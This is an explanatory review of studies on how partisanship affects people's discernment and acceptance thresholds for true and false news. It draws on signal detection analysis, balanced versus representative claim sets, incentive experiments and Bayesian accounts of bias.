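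A one-standard-deviation increase in congeniality lowered the threshold for accepting a claim by 0.66 (95% credible interval 0.64 to 0.69) but raised discernment (d′) by only 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11). The researchers had preregistered the threshold prediction, and their analysis of discernment was exploratory.

The American study's figure of 0.66 matches only by coincidence, because it is the whole gap in threshold between congenial and uncongenial headlines. The Argentine figure is the change per standard deviation of congeniality, so the thresholds for statements one standard deviation above and below the average are about 1.3 apart. The Argentine participants also saw each politician's name and photograph, so some of the effect may reflect trust in the speaker more than agreement with the claim.

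Slightly better discernment for congenial statements doesn't guarantee more correct answers about them. If half the claims are true, a judge with a d′ of 1 who accepts nearly everything (c = −1.5) is right 57% of the time, while a judge with a d′ of 0.8 and a neutral threshold (c = 0) is right 66% of the time.

The Argentine results also give little support to the "lazy" half of Pennycook and Rand's argument. People with higher reflection scores were more sceptical of all statements, but the study found no reliable link between reflection and discernment. Weak measurement may explain this, since the researchers planned to use a six-puzzle reflection test but used a three-puzzle version by mistake.

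The broadest evidence comes from *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay's 2025 meta-analysis of 67 articles with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. They found no evidence that discernment depends on whether news matches people's politics, but people were clearly more sceptical of news that went against their politics.

Studies that do find a difference in discernment mostly find a small one in favour of congenial claims. One possible reason is that people follow their own side's news more closely, and so recognise more of the true stories. In the control group of the time-pressure experiment, the estimate pointed slightly the other way, though the interval around it included zero. None of these studies shows the large loss of discernment for congenial claims that Pennycook and Rand took to be the mark of partisan bias. (Whether Democrats discern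 as well as Republicans, or supporters of vaccines as well as opponents, is a separate question, because these comparisons average over the camps.)

### Predicting who believes falsehoods

Gawronski and colleagues also asked whether poor discernment or partisan acceptance bias matters more for belief in false headlines. They pooled the truth judgments from their four experiments and used both scores to predict how many false headlines each person accepted. False alarms go into the calculation of d′ and c, so a simple correlation would be partly circular. They therefore calculated the scores from the odd-numbered headlines and predicted answers to the even-numbered ones, then did the reverse.

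*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* repeats the analysis with a third predictor, the person's overall threshold. The table gives the results of both analyses. Each coefficient is the change in falsehoods accepted, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor. Each cell has two figures because responses to each half of the headlines were used to predict responses to the other half.

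| Claims | Predictor | Congenial falsehoods | Uncongenial falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, Gawronski and colleagues | Discernment | −.07, −.02 | −.09, −.10 |
| | Partisan acceptance bias | .38, .44 | −.40, −.34 |
| Politics, *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* | Discernment | −.27, −.14 | −.19, −.32 |
| | Overall threshold | −.67, −.49 | −.55, −.64 |
| | Partisan acceptance bias | .14, .37 | −.52, −.35 |
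| Vaccines, *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* | Discernment | −.30, −.58 | −.42, −.04 |
| | Overall threshold | −.15, −.20 | −.24, −.20 |
| | Partisan acceptance bias | .54, .23 | −.62, −.48 |

Gawronski and colleagues concluded from their own results that partisan bias is a stronger and more reliable predictor than discernment. That fairly describes their four experiments, but the later studies complicate it. When the analysis included the overall threshold, which is how readily a person believes claims in general, it was the best predictor of belief in political falsehoods, ahead of how strongly the person favoured their own side.

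The overall threshold mattered much less for vaccines, perhaps because participants hardly differed in it. Its standard deviation was 0.24, compared with 0.50 in the political study. Coefficients like these depend on how much the people in a sample differ, so they do not give a general ranking of causes.

The directions of these associations are more consistent than their sizes. Better discernment and a higher overall threshold both go with less belief in congenial and uncongenial falsehoods. A larger bias goes with more belief in congenial falsehoods and less belief in uncongenial ones, by similar amounts. As with Maya, real participants' bias has much more to do with which falsehoods they believe than with how many. A study that used only congenial falsehoods would therefore make bias look like a general susceptibility to misinformation, while one that used only uncongenial falsehoods would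 make it look protective.

### Rejected truths and accepted falsehoods

Partisan acceptance bias leads people to reject uncongenial truths and accept congenial falsehoods. The first error is more common in these studies, although worries about misinformation usually concern the second. In the fourth experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, the average scores imply that people rejected about 62% of uncongenial truths and accepted about 48% of congenial falsehoods. The difference is wider in the 80-headline political study, where the averages imply about 67% and 38% if discernment was the same for congenial and uncongenial headlines.

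It is tempting to infer that partisanship makes people closed-minded more than it makes them gullible. The formulas suggest a different explanation. If d′ is the same for both groups of claims, the two error rates are

share of uncongenial truths rejected = Φ(c for uncongenial claims − d′/2)

share of congenial falsehoods accepted = Φ(−c for congenial claims − d′/2)

where Φ again reverses the z-transform. The rates are equal when the two thresholds lie equally far from zero on opposite sides, for example at 0.4 and −0.4. Widening the gap around zero raises both rates by the same amount. They come apart only when the average of the two thresholds is not zero, which is to say when the person is strict or lenient towards claims in general.

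Participants in both studies were strict overall, with an average threshold of about 0.17 in the fourth experiment and 0.38 in the 80-headline study. The difference between the two error rates is larger in the 80-headline study. If participants in the fourth experiment had been neutral overall but kept their bias of 0.80, both error rates would have been about 55%.

Maya's errors show the same thing. She rejects 54 uncongenial truths and accepts 40 congenial falsehoods. With a single threshold, she would still have rejected about 42 of those truths and accepted about 29 of those falsehoods, so her bias adds roughly 12 wrongful rejections and 11 wrongful acceptances. The rest of the difference between the two totals comes from her general strictness, which doesn't depend on her politics.

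This strictness seems to be common in research on news. Pfänder and Altay found that across the studies they pooled, people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. The experiments may contribute to this, since participants who know they are judging a mixture of true and false headlines have reason to be wary, and in many studies half of the headlines are false. Outside the laboratory, most of what people read and hear is true, and earlier research on truth judgments suggests that they normally accept it quite readily.

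A different error could therefore be more common where people are more trusting. If both of Maya's thresholds were 0.35 lower, her discernment and bias would not change, but she would reject 40 uncongenial truths and accept 54 congenial falsehoods.

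## Are people on opposing sides equally good at telling true from false?

In the largest American studies, Democrats and liberals are moderately better than Republicans and conservatives at telling true political claims from false ones. But part of that gap comes from the claims being judged. Widely shared truths have tended to favour the left and widely shared falsehoods the right. With that mix of claims, a liberal and a conservative who are equally discerning and equally biased toward their own side will get different scores.

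Comparing groups of people is different from comparing congenial and uncongenial claims. Republicans could judge both kinds of headline equally well and still judge both less well than Democrats do.

### The gap in American samples

In the 31 American experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, Republicans' d′ was 0.42 lower than Democrats' (95% credible interval 0.32 to 0.51). The overall average was 1.19, which puts Democrats at about 1.37 and Republicans at about 0.95. Republicans were also slightly more inclined to call any headline true. Both parties favoured headlines that suited their own side, to a similar degree.

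Where participants were recruited and how headlines were shown affected d′ as much as party did. Participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, had a d′ 0.60 higher than participants from the survey marketplace Lucid. Showing the outlet's name next to the headline raised d′ by 0.44, and it helped Republicans more than Democrats, so the party gap depends partly on how experimenters present the headlines.

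Most of these experiments used headlines researchers had picked by hand. Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Susceptibility of Conservatives to Political Misperceptions*, wanted claims that Americans were likely to have seen. Every two weeks from January to June 2019, they looked at the 5,000 news stories with the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter in the past week. They chose 20 that had spread widely, ten clearly true and ten clearly false, and summarised each in a short statement. YouGov, a polling company, then asked a representative panel that began with 1,204 people to rate the statements from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The panel was asked about 240 statements over 12 rounds.

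Garrett and Bond measured discernment by the area under each person's ROC curve. The area was smaller for more conservative people, and the estimate for strong conservatives was closer to chance than to the estimate for strong liberals. Conservatives also had a lower overall threshold for calling claims true.

Garrett and Bond also asked online workers from both parties whom each statement would help if it were true. By their ratings, 65% of the true statements helped the left and 10% helped the right, while 45.8% of the false ones helped the right and 23.3% helped the left. In Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), Garrett says that both sides make errors that suit them, but that "the deck is stacked against conservatives".

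### How equal judges get unequal scores

Maya, the invented judge from earlier, has a d′ of 0.78 for both congenial and uncongenial claims, and a bias of 0.62. Suppose she is a liberal and Leo is a conservative with the same discernment and bias. For claims that favour neither side, suppose both use a threshold midway between their thresholds for congenial and uncongenial claims. The table shows what their average results would be on 240 claims with the same mix of slants as Garrett and Bond's.

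| | Truths accepted (of 120) | Falsehoods accepted (of 120) | Errors | d′ from all claims together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (liberal) | 77.6 | 32.2 | 74.6 | 0.99 |
| Leo (conservative) | 61.8 | 37.9 | 96.1 | 0.52 |

Leo appears to be about half as discerning as Maya. Most of the claims that suit Maya are true, so her bias mostly leads her to accept truths, while Leo's mostly leads him to accept falsehoods. If half the truths and half the falsehoods had suited each side, both would have scored 0.74.

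A ROC curve drawn from all the claims together has the same weakness. It removes the effect of a person's overall threshold, but not the effect of using different thresholds for congenial and uncongenial claims, because it still compares uncongenial truths with congenial falsehoods.

Garrett and Bond could check for this because the mix of claims changed between rounds. In their model, the predicted area for an average participant rose from .63 to .77 as the share of truths favouring the participant's party rose from 10% to 90%. It fell from .71 to .60 as the share of falsehoods favouring that party rose over the same range. The mix of claims had a large effect, but conservatives still scored lower after Garrett and Bond adjusted for it.

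Some of the remaining gap might still come from the claims, since the adjustment covered how many favoured each party but not how strongly they did so or how hard they were to judge. The overall thresholds suggest that the claims don't fully explain the gap. More of the 240 claims favoured the left than the right, so a bias of equal size on both sides should make liberals more accepting overall, as in the example, where c is 0.12 for Maya and 0.22 for Leo. Garrett and Bond found that conservatives were more accepting, so the two groups in their panel must also have differed in some other way, though not necessarily in discernment.

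### When researchers balance the claims

A more direct test is to give both parties a set of headlines in which truths and falsehoods favour each side equally often. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) tested 500 Americans on 70 true and 70 false headlines. Of the false headlines, 54 favoured Republicans and 16 favoured Democrats, while 39 of the true ones favoured Democrats and 31 favoured Republicans. They then repeated the analysis on a balanced subset of 64 headlines, 16 for each combination of truth and slant.

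Democrats were more discerning on both the full set and the balanced one. Partial eta squared for party was .26 and .13 respectively, but these figures come from analyses with different designs. Judging from the test statistics, the gap in d′ was about 0.6 on the full set and about 0.4 on the balanced one, so balancing seems to have removed about a third of the gap.

Strong Republicans were less discerning than weak Republicans, but strong Democrats were more discerning than weak Democrats. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. After adjusting for each person's accuracy, these ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both parties. Republicans made more mistakes than Democrats but were not unusually confident in them.

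Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) got a different result in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, which used a more realistic supply of news. He collected 775,282 American news items that Google News had listed over nine months in 2019 and 2020, and 710 items that three fact-checking sites had rated completely true or completely false. He drew 40 political items at random from each collection, 49 true and 31 false in total. The false items leaned about half a point further right than the true ones on a five-point scale. A sample of 1,393 Americans then each rated eight items for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 6.

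The model predicted that extreme liberals would rate true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, and extreme conservatives only 0.6 points higher. But the difference between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear when Clemm von Hohenberg drew subsets of the data with more evenly balanced slants.

Clemm von Hohenberg also showed how much a result can depend on a few headlines, using the second study in Pennycook and Rand's *Lazy, Not Biased*. In that study, which used 24 headlines balanced for truth and slant, supporters of Hillary Clinton told true from false better than supporters of Donald Trump. He reran the comparison 500 times, each time using 16 of the 24 headlines, picked at random but with the same balance. Clinton supporters did significantly better in only 49.2% of these trials. Every trial included the same participants, so only the choice of headlines could have changed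 the result.

These studies suggest that American partisans still differ in discernment after the claims are balanced, though by less than the raw scores indicate. Dobbs and colleagues had 64 balanced judgments from each person, compared with at most eight in Clemm von Hohenberg's study, so their estimate of discernment on balanced claims is probably more reliable. The meta-analysis produced a quite close estimate. Its regression also had a separate term for congeniality, which should account for much of the effect that separates Maya from Leo.

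### What balanced and representative sets can show

A balanced set shows whether two groups do equally well on similar material. If Leo and Maya score the same on it, we can infer that Leo's extra errors elsewhere come from what he reads. But balancing also removes a difference that exists outside the laboratory. Leo would believe more falsehoods than Maya if they both read what was circulating in 2019, and a researcher who used only balanced sets would miss this.

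Using equal numbers of claims that favour the left and the right doesn't guarantee that both sets are equally hard to judge. Only 12 of Garrett and Bond's 120 true claims favoured the right. A researcher who wanted 40 would have to include less widely shared claims, which conservatives would be less likely to recognise.

A representative set of the claims in circulation shows which group ends up with more mistaken beliefs. It can't show by itself whether the difference comes from the group or from the mix of claims, and the result may change when the mix does. Garrett and Bond suspect that the president's habit of promoting convenient falsehoods helped skew the mix in 2019, and they leave open whether the pattern depends on which party is in power.

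Even the realistic sets were realistic only in some respects. Garrett and Bond fixed the share of false claims at half. In Clemm von Hohenberg's set, 39% of claims were false because he drew equally from Google News and the fact-checkers. Both sets are better evidence of which side truths and falsehoods favour than of how common falsehoods are.

People also choose much of what they read. Clemm von Hohenberg simulated this by keeping each group's ratings of all the items that leaned its way but only a few of those that leaned the other way. Predicted discernment fell from 1.13 to 1.05 for extreme liberals and hardly changed for extreme conservatives, whose false items had mostly leaned their way to begin with, so the gap between the groups narrowed. Conservatives in the simulation saw 25 false items, compared with about 14 for liberals.

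His design uses both kinds of set. He sampled claims, measured the slant of each, and then balanced them, so he could report the difference before and after balancing. This requires a large pool of claims because balancing discards some of them.

### Vaccines and the war in Ukraine

Groups defined by opinion on one issue, instead of by party, can also differ in discernment. Nahon, Ng and Gawronski (2024), in *Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines*, ran three preregistered experiments with 961 people in the United States and Britain. Participants' ability to tell true claims about the vaccines from false ones varied with their prior attitude to the vaccines. Participants also strongly favoured claims that fitted their attitude, and this bias predicted belief in false claims much better than poor discernment did.

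A difference like this is hard to attribute to ability, because people's opinions of a vaccine depend partly on what they believe about it. Knowing the facts may have led some participants to their attitude. Party loyalty is less likely to depend on whether someone knows that a particular headline is true.

*Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 19-country survey on Russia's war in Ukraine. In April and May 2022, respondents rated ten true or false statements, some favourable to Russia and some unfavourable. Going from the lowest to the highest score on pro-Russian attitudes was associated with a drop of .042 in the area under the ROC curve, after adjustment for news habits, education and other characteristics. That is a small drop for such a large difference in opinion. Country averages for the area ranged from .560 in Greece to .630 in Switzerland.

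This measure also combines discernment with bias. Respondents' average area was about .66 for the pro-Russian and anti-Russian statements separately, but only .615 for all ten together. Most people were much more sceptical of pro-Russian statements, so they often found a true pro-Russian statement less believable than a false anti-Russian one, which counts as poor discernment in the combined figure.

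Pro-Russian attitudes were also associated with a response bias that was stronger by 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gehle and colleagues' index measures how far a person's overall threshold is from neutral in either direction, so a high score could mean that someone doubts nearly everything. A high score therefore does not show that these respondents favoured Russia's claims.

### Which side is more biased?

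The studies disagree about whether partisan acceptance bias is stronger on the left or the right. Sultan and colleagues found no credible difference between the parties. Clemm von Hohenberg found more bias among liberals. Extreme liberals rated items that fit their politics about 0.56 points higher than items that didn't, while extreme conservatives showed no reliable preference. In Dobbs and colleagues' balanced set of headlines, Republicans leaned towards judging pro-Republican headlines true and pro-Democrat ones false, while Democrats were stricter with headlines that favoured their own party.

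The choice of claims may explain much of this disagreement. In Clemm von Hohenberg's set, claims that suited liberals were more often true, so a liberal could seem biased just by recognising true claims. When his model accounted for whether each claim was true, the asymmetry in bias was no longer statistically significant. It also tended to disappear when he balanced the claims.

Dobbs and colleagues balanced their headlines for truth, but participants overall set a threshold about 0.3 higher for pro-Democrat headlines than for pro-Republican ones. If the pro-Democrat headlines were simply less plausible, Democrats would seem hard on their own side and Republicans would seem more biased than they were. Democrats' threshold was about 0.17 higher than Republicans' on pro-Republican headlines and about 0.06 lower on pro-Democrat ones, which would fit a bias of roughly 0.1 in each party. Ratings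 from people who support neither party could help show how plausible the headlines were, but Dobbs and colleagues recruited only Democrats and Republicans.

*(Don’t) Stop Believing* reports an online experiment in which 992 participants judged the credibility of 16 social media posts, some true and some false, that supported left-wing or right-wing views. It divides partisan bias into confirmation bias, a preference for posts that match one's beliefs, and disconfirmation bias, a tendency to reject posts that conflict with them. Right-wing participants had stronger confirmation bias, while left-wing participants had stronger disconfirmation bias.

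Both results concern the right-wing posts, which right-wing participants were especially ready to accept and left-wing participants especially ready to reject. The results need not reflect two different habits of mind, because they would also appear if the two groups disagreed more about the right-wing posts than about the left-wing ones, as Democrats and Republicans did about the headlines in Dobbs and colleagues' balanced set.

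## Is it irrational to accept congenial claims more readily?

Accepting congenial claims more readily is not necessarily irrational. Someone who believes that congenial claims are true more often than uncongenial ones should accept them more readily. When people discern truth as poorly as they do in most headline studies, even a small difference in this prior belief justifies a large difference in how readily they accept the two kinds of claim. But prior belief can't be the whole explanation, because in one experiment people still trusted congenial news more when their own stated beliefs gave them no reason to. And even when the prior belief is reasonable, relying on it can still make someone a poor judge of the particular claims they are shown.

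### The best threshold depends on what the judge expects

The Bayesian defence of partisan acceptance bias holds that people can reasonably accept a claim on less evidence when their prior beliefs already make it likely. Similarly, a doctor needs less evidence to diagnose flu in January than in July, because flu is more common in January and the same cough is more likely to be flu. The defence is named after Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine a prior belief with new evidence.

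Suppose a judge wants to make as few errors as possible and minds both kinds equally. She should call a claim true whenever she thinks it more likely to be true than false. Before she reads it, her odds that it is true are p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate she believes in for claims of that kind. Its plausibility then changes the odds. In the standard model, a claim that lies x standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves is e^(d′x) times as likely to turn up among true claims as among false ones, and by Bayes' rule she multiplies her odds by that number. The odds reach even at the best threshold:

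c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If she believes half the claims are true, c* is 0. If she believes more than half are true, c* is negative, so she should be lenient.

The average participant in the political study in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* had a d′ of 0.52 and a bias of 0.66. If the two thresholds lay evenly around zero, they would be −0.33 and 0.33. Multiplying 0.33 by 0.52 gives 0.17, and a p of about 54% makes the logarithm in the formula −0.17. A person with this discernment who believes that 54% of congenial headlines and 46% of uncongenial ones are true should therefore show exactly this much bias. (Participants were in fact strict overall, with thresholds of about 0.05 and 0.71. Those would suit someone who believes that 49% and 41% are true, which is much the same gap.)

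Such a small difference in belief can justify so large a shift because the participants' discernment was weak. With a d′ of 0.52, one extra standard deviation of plausibility multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.7, compared with 7.4 for a d′ of 2. When plausibility is such weak evidence, a claim must seem much more plausible to overcome even a slight prior doubt. The table gives the best bias for someone who holds the same 54% and 46% beliefs at different levels of discernment.

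| d′ | Best bias |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 2.00 | 0.17 |
| 3.00 | 0.11 |

At a d′ of 0, a claim's plausibility gives no information about whether it is true. Someone who believed that 51% of congenial claims and 49% of uncongenial ones were true should then accept every congenial claim and reject all the others, so a large bias need not reflect a strong partisan belief. In the vaccine study, where d′ was 1.21, the bias of 0.90 was only about a third larger than in the political study. But justifying it would take beliefs of 63% and 37%, a gap three times as wide as the one needed to justify the political study's bias.

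People would also find it hard to discover from experience that their beliefs about base rates are mistaken. A judge with a d′ of 0.52 and no bias is right about 60.3% of the time. With a bias of 0.66, she is right 60.8% of the time if the 54% and 46% beliefs are correct, and 59.7% of the time if half the claims on each side are true. Either way, the bias changes her accuracy by about one headline in 190, which nobody would notice.

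### Trusting a report because it fits

The same defence applies to judging sources. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, point out that people can rationally conclude that a source is unreliable when its report contradicts much of what they know.

Suppose a woman is 70% sure that a policy reduced crime, and she reads about it in an unfamiliar newspaper. She thinks it equally likely that the paper is always right or that it prints conclusions at random. If it reports that the policy worked, Bayes' rule raises her trust in the paper from 50% to 58% and her belief in the policy from 70% to 88%. If it reports that the policy failed, her trust falls to 38% and her belief to 44%. She trusts the congenial report more, even if she has no wish to have her view confirmed, but the uncongenial report still leads her to think that the policy probably failed.

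She gives both reports the same weight. Each is three times as likely to appear if it is correct as if it is wrong, so she multiplies or divides her odds by three, depending on whether the report supports or contradicts the claim. If she judged the paper good because it agreed with her, and then gave its report extra weight because the paper was good, she would count her prior belief twice.

Dan Kahan, a leading proponent of the idea of politically motivated reasoning, makes the same distinction. In a passage that Bago and colleagues quote, he explains that a proper Bayesian weighs evidence by criteria unrelated to group loyalty, while a motivated reasoner adjusts the weight to fit the positions of a group that matters to their identity. Adjusting it to fit one's own prior belief is also a mistake, but a nonpolitical one, which Kahan calls confirmation bias.

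### Why the threshold can't identify a motive

Motivational accounts start from what people get from their beliefs. People like having a cherished belief confirmed and dislike having it threatened, and a belief can also mark someone as a loyal member of a group. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a resulting trade-off between identity and accuracy, in which people who value their identity more can come to believe misinformation.

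This trade-off can produce exactly the same thresholds as a prior belief. The formula for c* assumes that both errors are equally bad. If the judge doesn't see them that way, she adds the logarithm of the weight she gives a false alarm divided by the weight she gives a miss, before dividing by d′. Suppose she believes that half of all headlines are true, whichever side they favour, but minds wrongly accepting an uncongenial headline 19% more than wrongly rejecting one, and the reverse for congenial headlines. With a d′ of 0.52, her bias is again 0.66. A researcher who sees only her answers can't tell whether she expects her side to be right or dislikes admitting that it is wrong.

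*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* used personality measures to test two explanations of the bias. If bias protects people's feelings and sense of belonging, it should be weaker in people with high self-esteem and stronger in those who are anxious or have a strong need to belong. If it comes from firm prior beliefs, it should be stronger in overconfident people and weaker in those who readily admit that they might be wrong. The researchers predicted that ten of their 15 measures would be related to bias, but none of them was reliably related to it in both the political and the vaccine study. This counts a little against both explanations, though such broad traits may be too weakly linked to how people judge headlines for the studies to detect. Gawronski and colleagues experimentally boosted or threatened people's self-image, but they couldn't decide between the explanations either.

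Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examine the two usual experimental designs for testing whether political motives distort reasoning. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics, then ask how good the study is. In the other, they attribute the same information to a party the reader supports or to one the reader opposes. People rate the congenial version more highly, and many researchers concluded that political motives had distorted their reasoning.

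Tappin and colleagues object that these designs change other things along with the motive. A conclusion that suits a reader's politics usually also fits what the reader already believes. If someone who has read for years that gun laws save lives sees a study that finds the opposite, she may suspect a flaw in it for the same reason that a physicist suspects a loose cable when an instrument shows a particle travelling faster than light. A party's name also affects both how welcome the information is and how reliable it seems.

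One remedy is to measure prior beliefs separately from party, since people don't always believe what their party does. Bago and colleagues cite a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans accepted that human activity contributes at least somewhat to global warming. In their experiments, Americans rated arguments for and against human-caused climate change. Some could take as long as they liked, while others had 28 seconds and had to remember a pattern of dots as they read. Having time to think brought people's ratings closer to their prior beliefs about the climate, but did not increase the effect of party once the researchers accounted for those beliefs.

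This is good evidence against the idea that people think hard to protect their party. It is weaker evidence on whether a motive shapes the first, quick reaction, and it can't show where the prior beliefs came from. A Republican who doubts climate change because his friends do, and then judges each new argument by that doubt, would look like a Bayesian in this experiment.

### An experiment that takes away the excuse

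In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) designed an experiment in which people's political beliefs had no bearing on how much they ought to trust a message. Participants first answered numerical questions by giving their median guess, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. For example, they were told that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and were asked for the rate in 2016 (the correct answer was 53).

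Suppose a Republican answers 60. She then sees a message saying that the true answer is greater than 60, or one saying that it is less. The message comes from one of two sources, chosen at random: True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. She doesn't know which one sent it, and has to state the chance that it was True News, from 0/10 to 10/10. More accurate answers at each stage improve her chance of a $10 bonus.

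By her own account, the true rate is as likely to be above 60 as below it, so the two messages are equally likely to be right. She already used her belief that crime rose under Obama, however strong, when she chose 60. So she has no reason to trust "greater than 60" more than "less than 60", unless she would like it to be true.

Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 with about 1,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, and analysed the answers of the 897 who preferred one party. On average, they thought a message favouring their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News than a message against it, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, which included gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States,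 fell in between. The gap was about 4 points for people who rated the two parties almost equally, and an estimated 14 points in the model for those who rated them at opposite extremes.

Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics. Their first guesses tended to be wrong in the direction that suited them, and Fake News messages, which were always wrong, pointed further in that direction. On neutral topics, participants did not trust Fake News more.

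The conclusion depends on people having reported their medians honestly and correctly. Thaler found similar results among participants whose stated ranges were symmetrical, for whom confusing the median with the mean would make no difference. Half the participants could revise their guess after seeing the message, and they followed messages that favoured their party more often than messages against it. This suggests that they had not exaggerated their first guess just to support their party, since they would then have had no reason to move further. People's first guesses may still have been less partisan than their considered opinions, and the message may have made them think again. Thaler has only indirect evidence against this, such as the nearly equal time people spent on welcome and unwelcome messages. The main results held up in a preregistered replication a year later.

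This 9-point gap is the best evidence here that motive contributes to the trust people place in congenial claims, because prior belief, the main rival explanation, predicts no gap. It is about as large as the difference in belief that could justify the whole bias in the 80-headline study. In Thaler's model, a motive adds to the logarithm of the odds, just as a prior belief does. Near even odds, 9 points is a difference of about 0.37 on that scale, and dividing by a d′ of 0.52 gives a bias of about 0.7. The tasks and participants differed, so this doesn't show that motive caused the bias in the headline study, only that a motive of ordinary strength would be enough to cause it, as would a modest prior belief.

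Partisans may still respond to evidence. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier research as a whole does not justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. Thaler designed the messages to be uninformative, and expects that precise information would make partisans less polarised.

### Do people believe their answers?

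Some of the bias may come from people misreporting what they believe. A party's supporter may call a damaging headline false despite knowing that it is true. Political scientists call this cheerleading, or expressive responding. If it explained all of the bias, the thresholds measured in headline studies would reflect what people like to say rather than what they think.

Researchers test for cheerleading by paying for correct answers, so that giving a wrong answer out of party loyalty costs money. Payment also changes people's motives without changing their prior beliefs. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, considers this kind of change essential for telling motivated from Bayesian reasoning, but argues that nobody has yet achieved it cleanly. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) reports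 that earlier experiments, including one by John Bullock and colleagues in 2015, consistently found that payment narrows partisan disagreement, though by very different amounts.

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) offered Americans up to a dollar for correctly judging 16 headlines. In the first of their four experiments, unpaid participants rated an average of 1.91 more congenial headlines than uncongenial ones as true. Among paid participants, the gap was 1.31, or 31% smaller. Nearly all of the change came from true but uncongenial headlines, which unpaid participants accepted 38% of the time and paid participants 52%. Payment had no reliable effect on belief in false headlines, whether congenial or uncongenial.

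If people had only been pretending, as the cheerleading account holds, they should also have stopped endorsing congenial falsehoods. Stein and colleagues found both changes when they used claims that participants were very unlikely to have seen before. They took 20 findings from social science journals, reversed half of them, and asked liberals and conservatives to judge each one true or false. The table shows the percentages of claims that 350 participants called true in the first study. The paid group gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The last two rows come from putting these averages into the formulas for d′ and c.

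| | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| True, congenial | 68.1% | 65.8% |
| True, uncongenial | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| False, congenial | 52.1% | 41.8% |
| False, uncongenial | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| Average d′ | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Partisan acceptance bias | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Payment improved discernment and removed about a third of the bias. In a second study, Stein and colleagues raised the payment to $1.50 per answer, and the partisan gap shrank by only 22%. So about two-thirds to four-fifths of the bias remained when people were paid, which is hard to explain if they were merely cheering for their party.

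It is less clear what the payments removed. Stein and colleagues think it was insincerity, while Rathje and colleagues regard the payments' effect as evidence that motives affect what people believe. Payment may also have made people more careful, since Rathje and colleagues' paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline. Or it may have led people to report what they expected fact-checkers to think. Rathje and colleagues doubt that this last possibility explains the whole effect, because simply reminding people that others value accuracy also raised acceptance of uncongenial truths, from 35% to 44%.

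The bias that remains when people are paid for accuracy doesn't have to come from prior beliefs. People may sincerely reach a conclusion because it is comforting, and payment can't make them abandon it if they don't know that comfort influenced them. Thaler's participants also had an incentive to be accurate, and they still trusted the messages they liked.

Stein and colleagues' third study raises a further problem for the Bayesian defence. Some of its 592 participants gained 50 cents for calling a true statement true, lost $1.50 for calling a false one true, and neither gained nor lost by answering "false". On those terms, it pays to call a statement true only if one is more than 75% sure of it. A judge with weak discernment and only a mild belief in her own side would rarely be that sure, so she would call very few statements true. With a d′ of 0.60 and beliefs of 54% and 46%, her partisan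 gap would be at most a third of its size when gains and losses are equal. In the study, the gap for true statements was hardly smaller than with equal stakes, and the gap for false statements was only about a quarter smaller. Either participants largely ignored the terms or, as Stein and colleagues conclude, they were confident, which is difficult to justify for people who do little better than chance.

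### Reasonable beliefs and poor judgments

Calling the bias irrational can mean that a judge departs from the evidence or from her own prior belief. A judge who accepts congenial claims more readily than equally plausible uncongenial ones departs from the evidence, because something besides plausibility affects her answers. She may still be answering exactly as she should given her prior belief. Thaler's participants did depart from their priors, because they had just stated that both messages were equally likely to be right. Signal detection measures can reveal a departure from the evidence, but to detect a departure from the prior, a researcher also has to know what the judge believed beforehand.

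A prior belief that one's own side is more often right can also be accurate for one side and badly wrong for the other. In the set of widely shared claims that Garrett and Bond collected in 2019, about 74% of those that helped the left were true, compared with 18% of those that helped the right. For Maya, the invented liberal with a d′ of 0.78, the best bias on that set would be about 3.3, five times her actual 0.62. Leo, her conservative counterpart, should have had an equally large bias against his own side. On a balanced set, neither should have any bias. Democrats and Republicans who judge the same headlines can't both be right that the headlines favoring their own side are more often true, although each might have good reason to think so from the news they usually see.

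Following Bayes' rule doesn't make the starting belief sound either, since someone can update faultlessly from a belief they first adopted because they liked it. Thaler found that differences in how much people trusted pro-Republican over pro-Democrat messages accounted for 13% of the variation in their political beliefs, compared with 7% for age, sex, race, income, education, religion and the political leaning of their state combined. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that people's priors come partly from earlier wishful thinking.

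It may be wrong to rely on even an accurate prior. A juror may know that most people tried in his county are guilty. If he convicts on that basis, he will often be right, but the court could have looked up the conviction rate without him. The court needs him to assess the evidence in this case, and the more he relies on the general rate, the less he adds.

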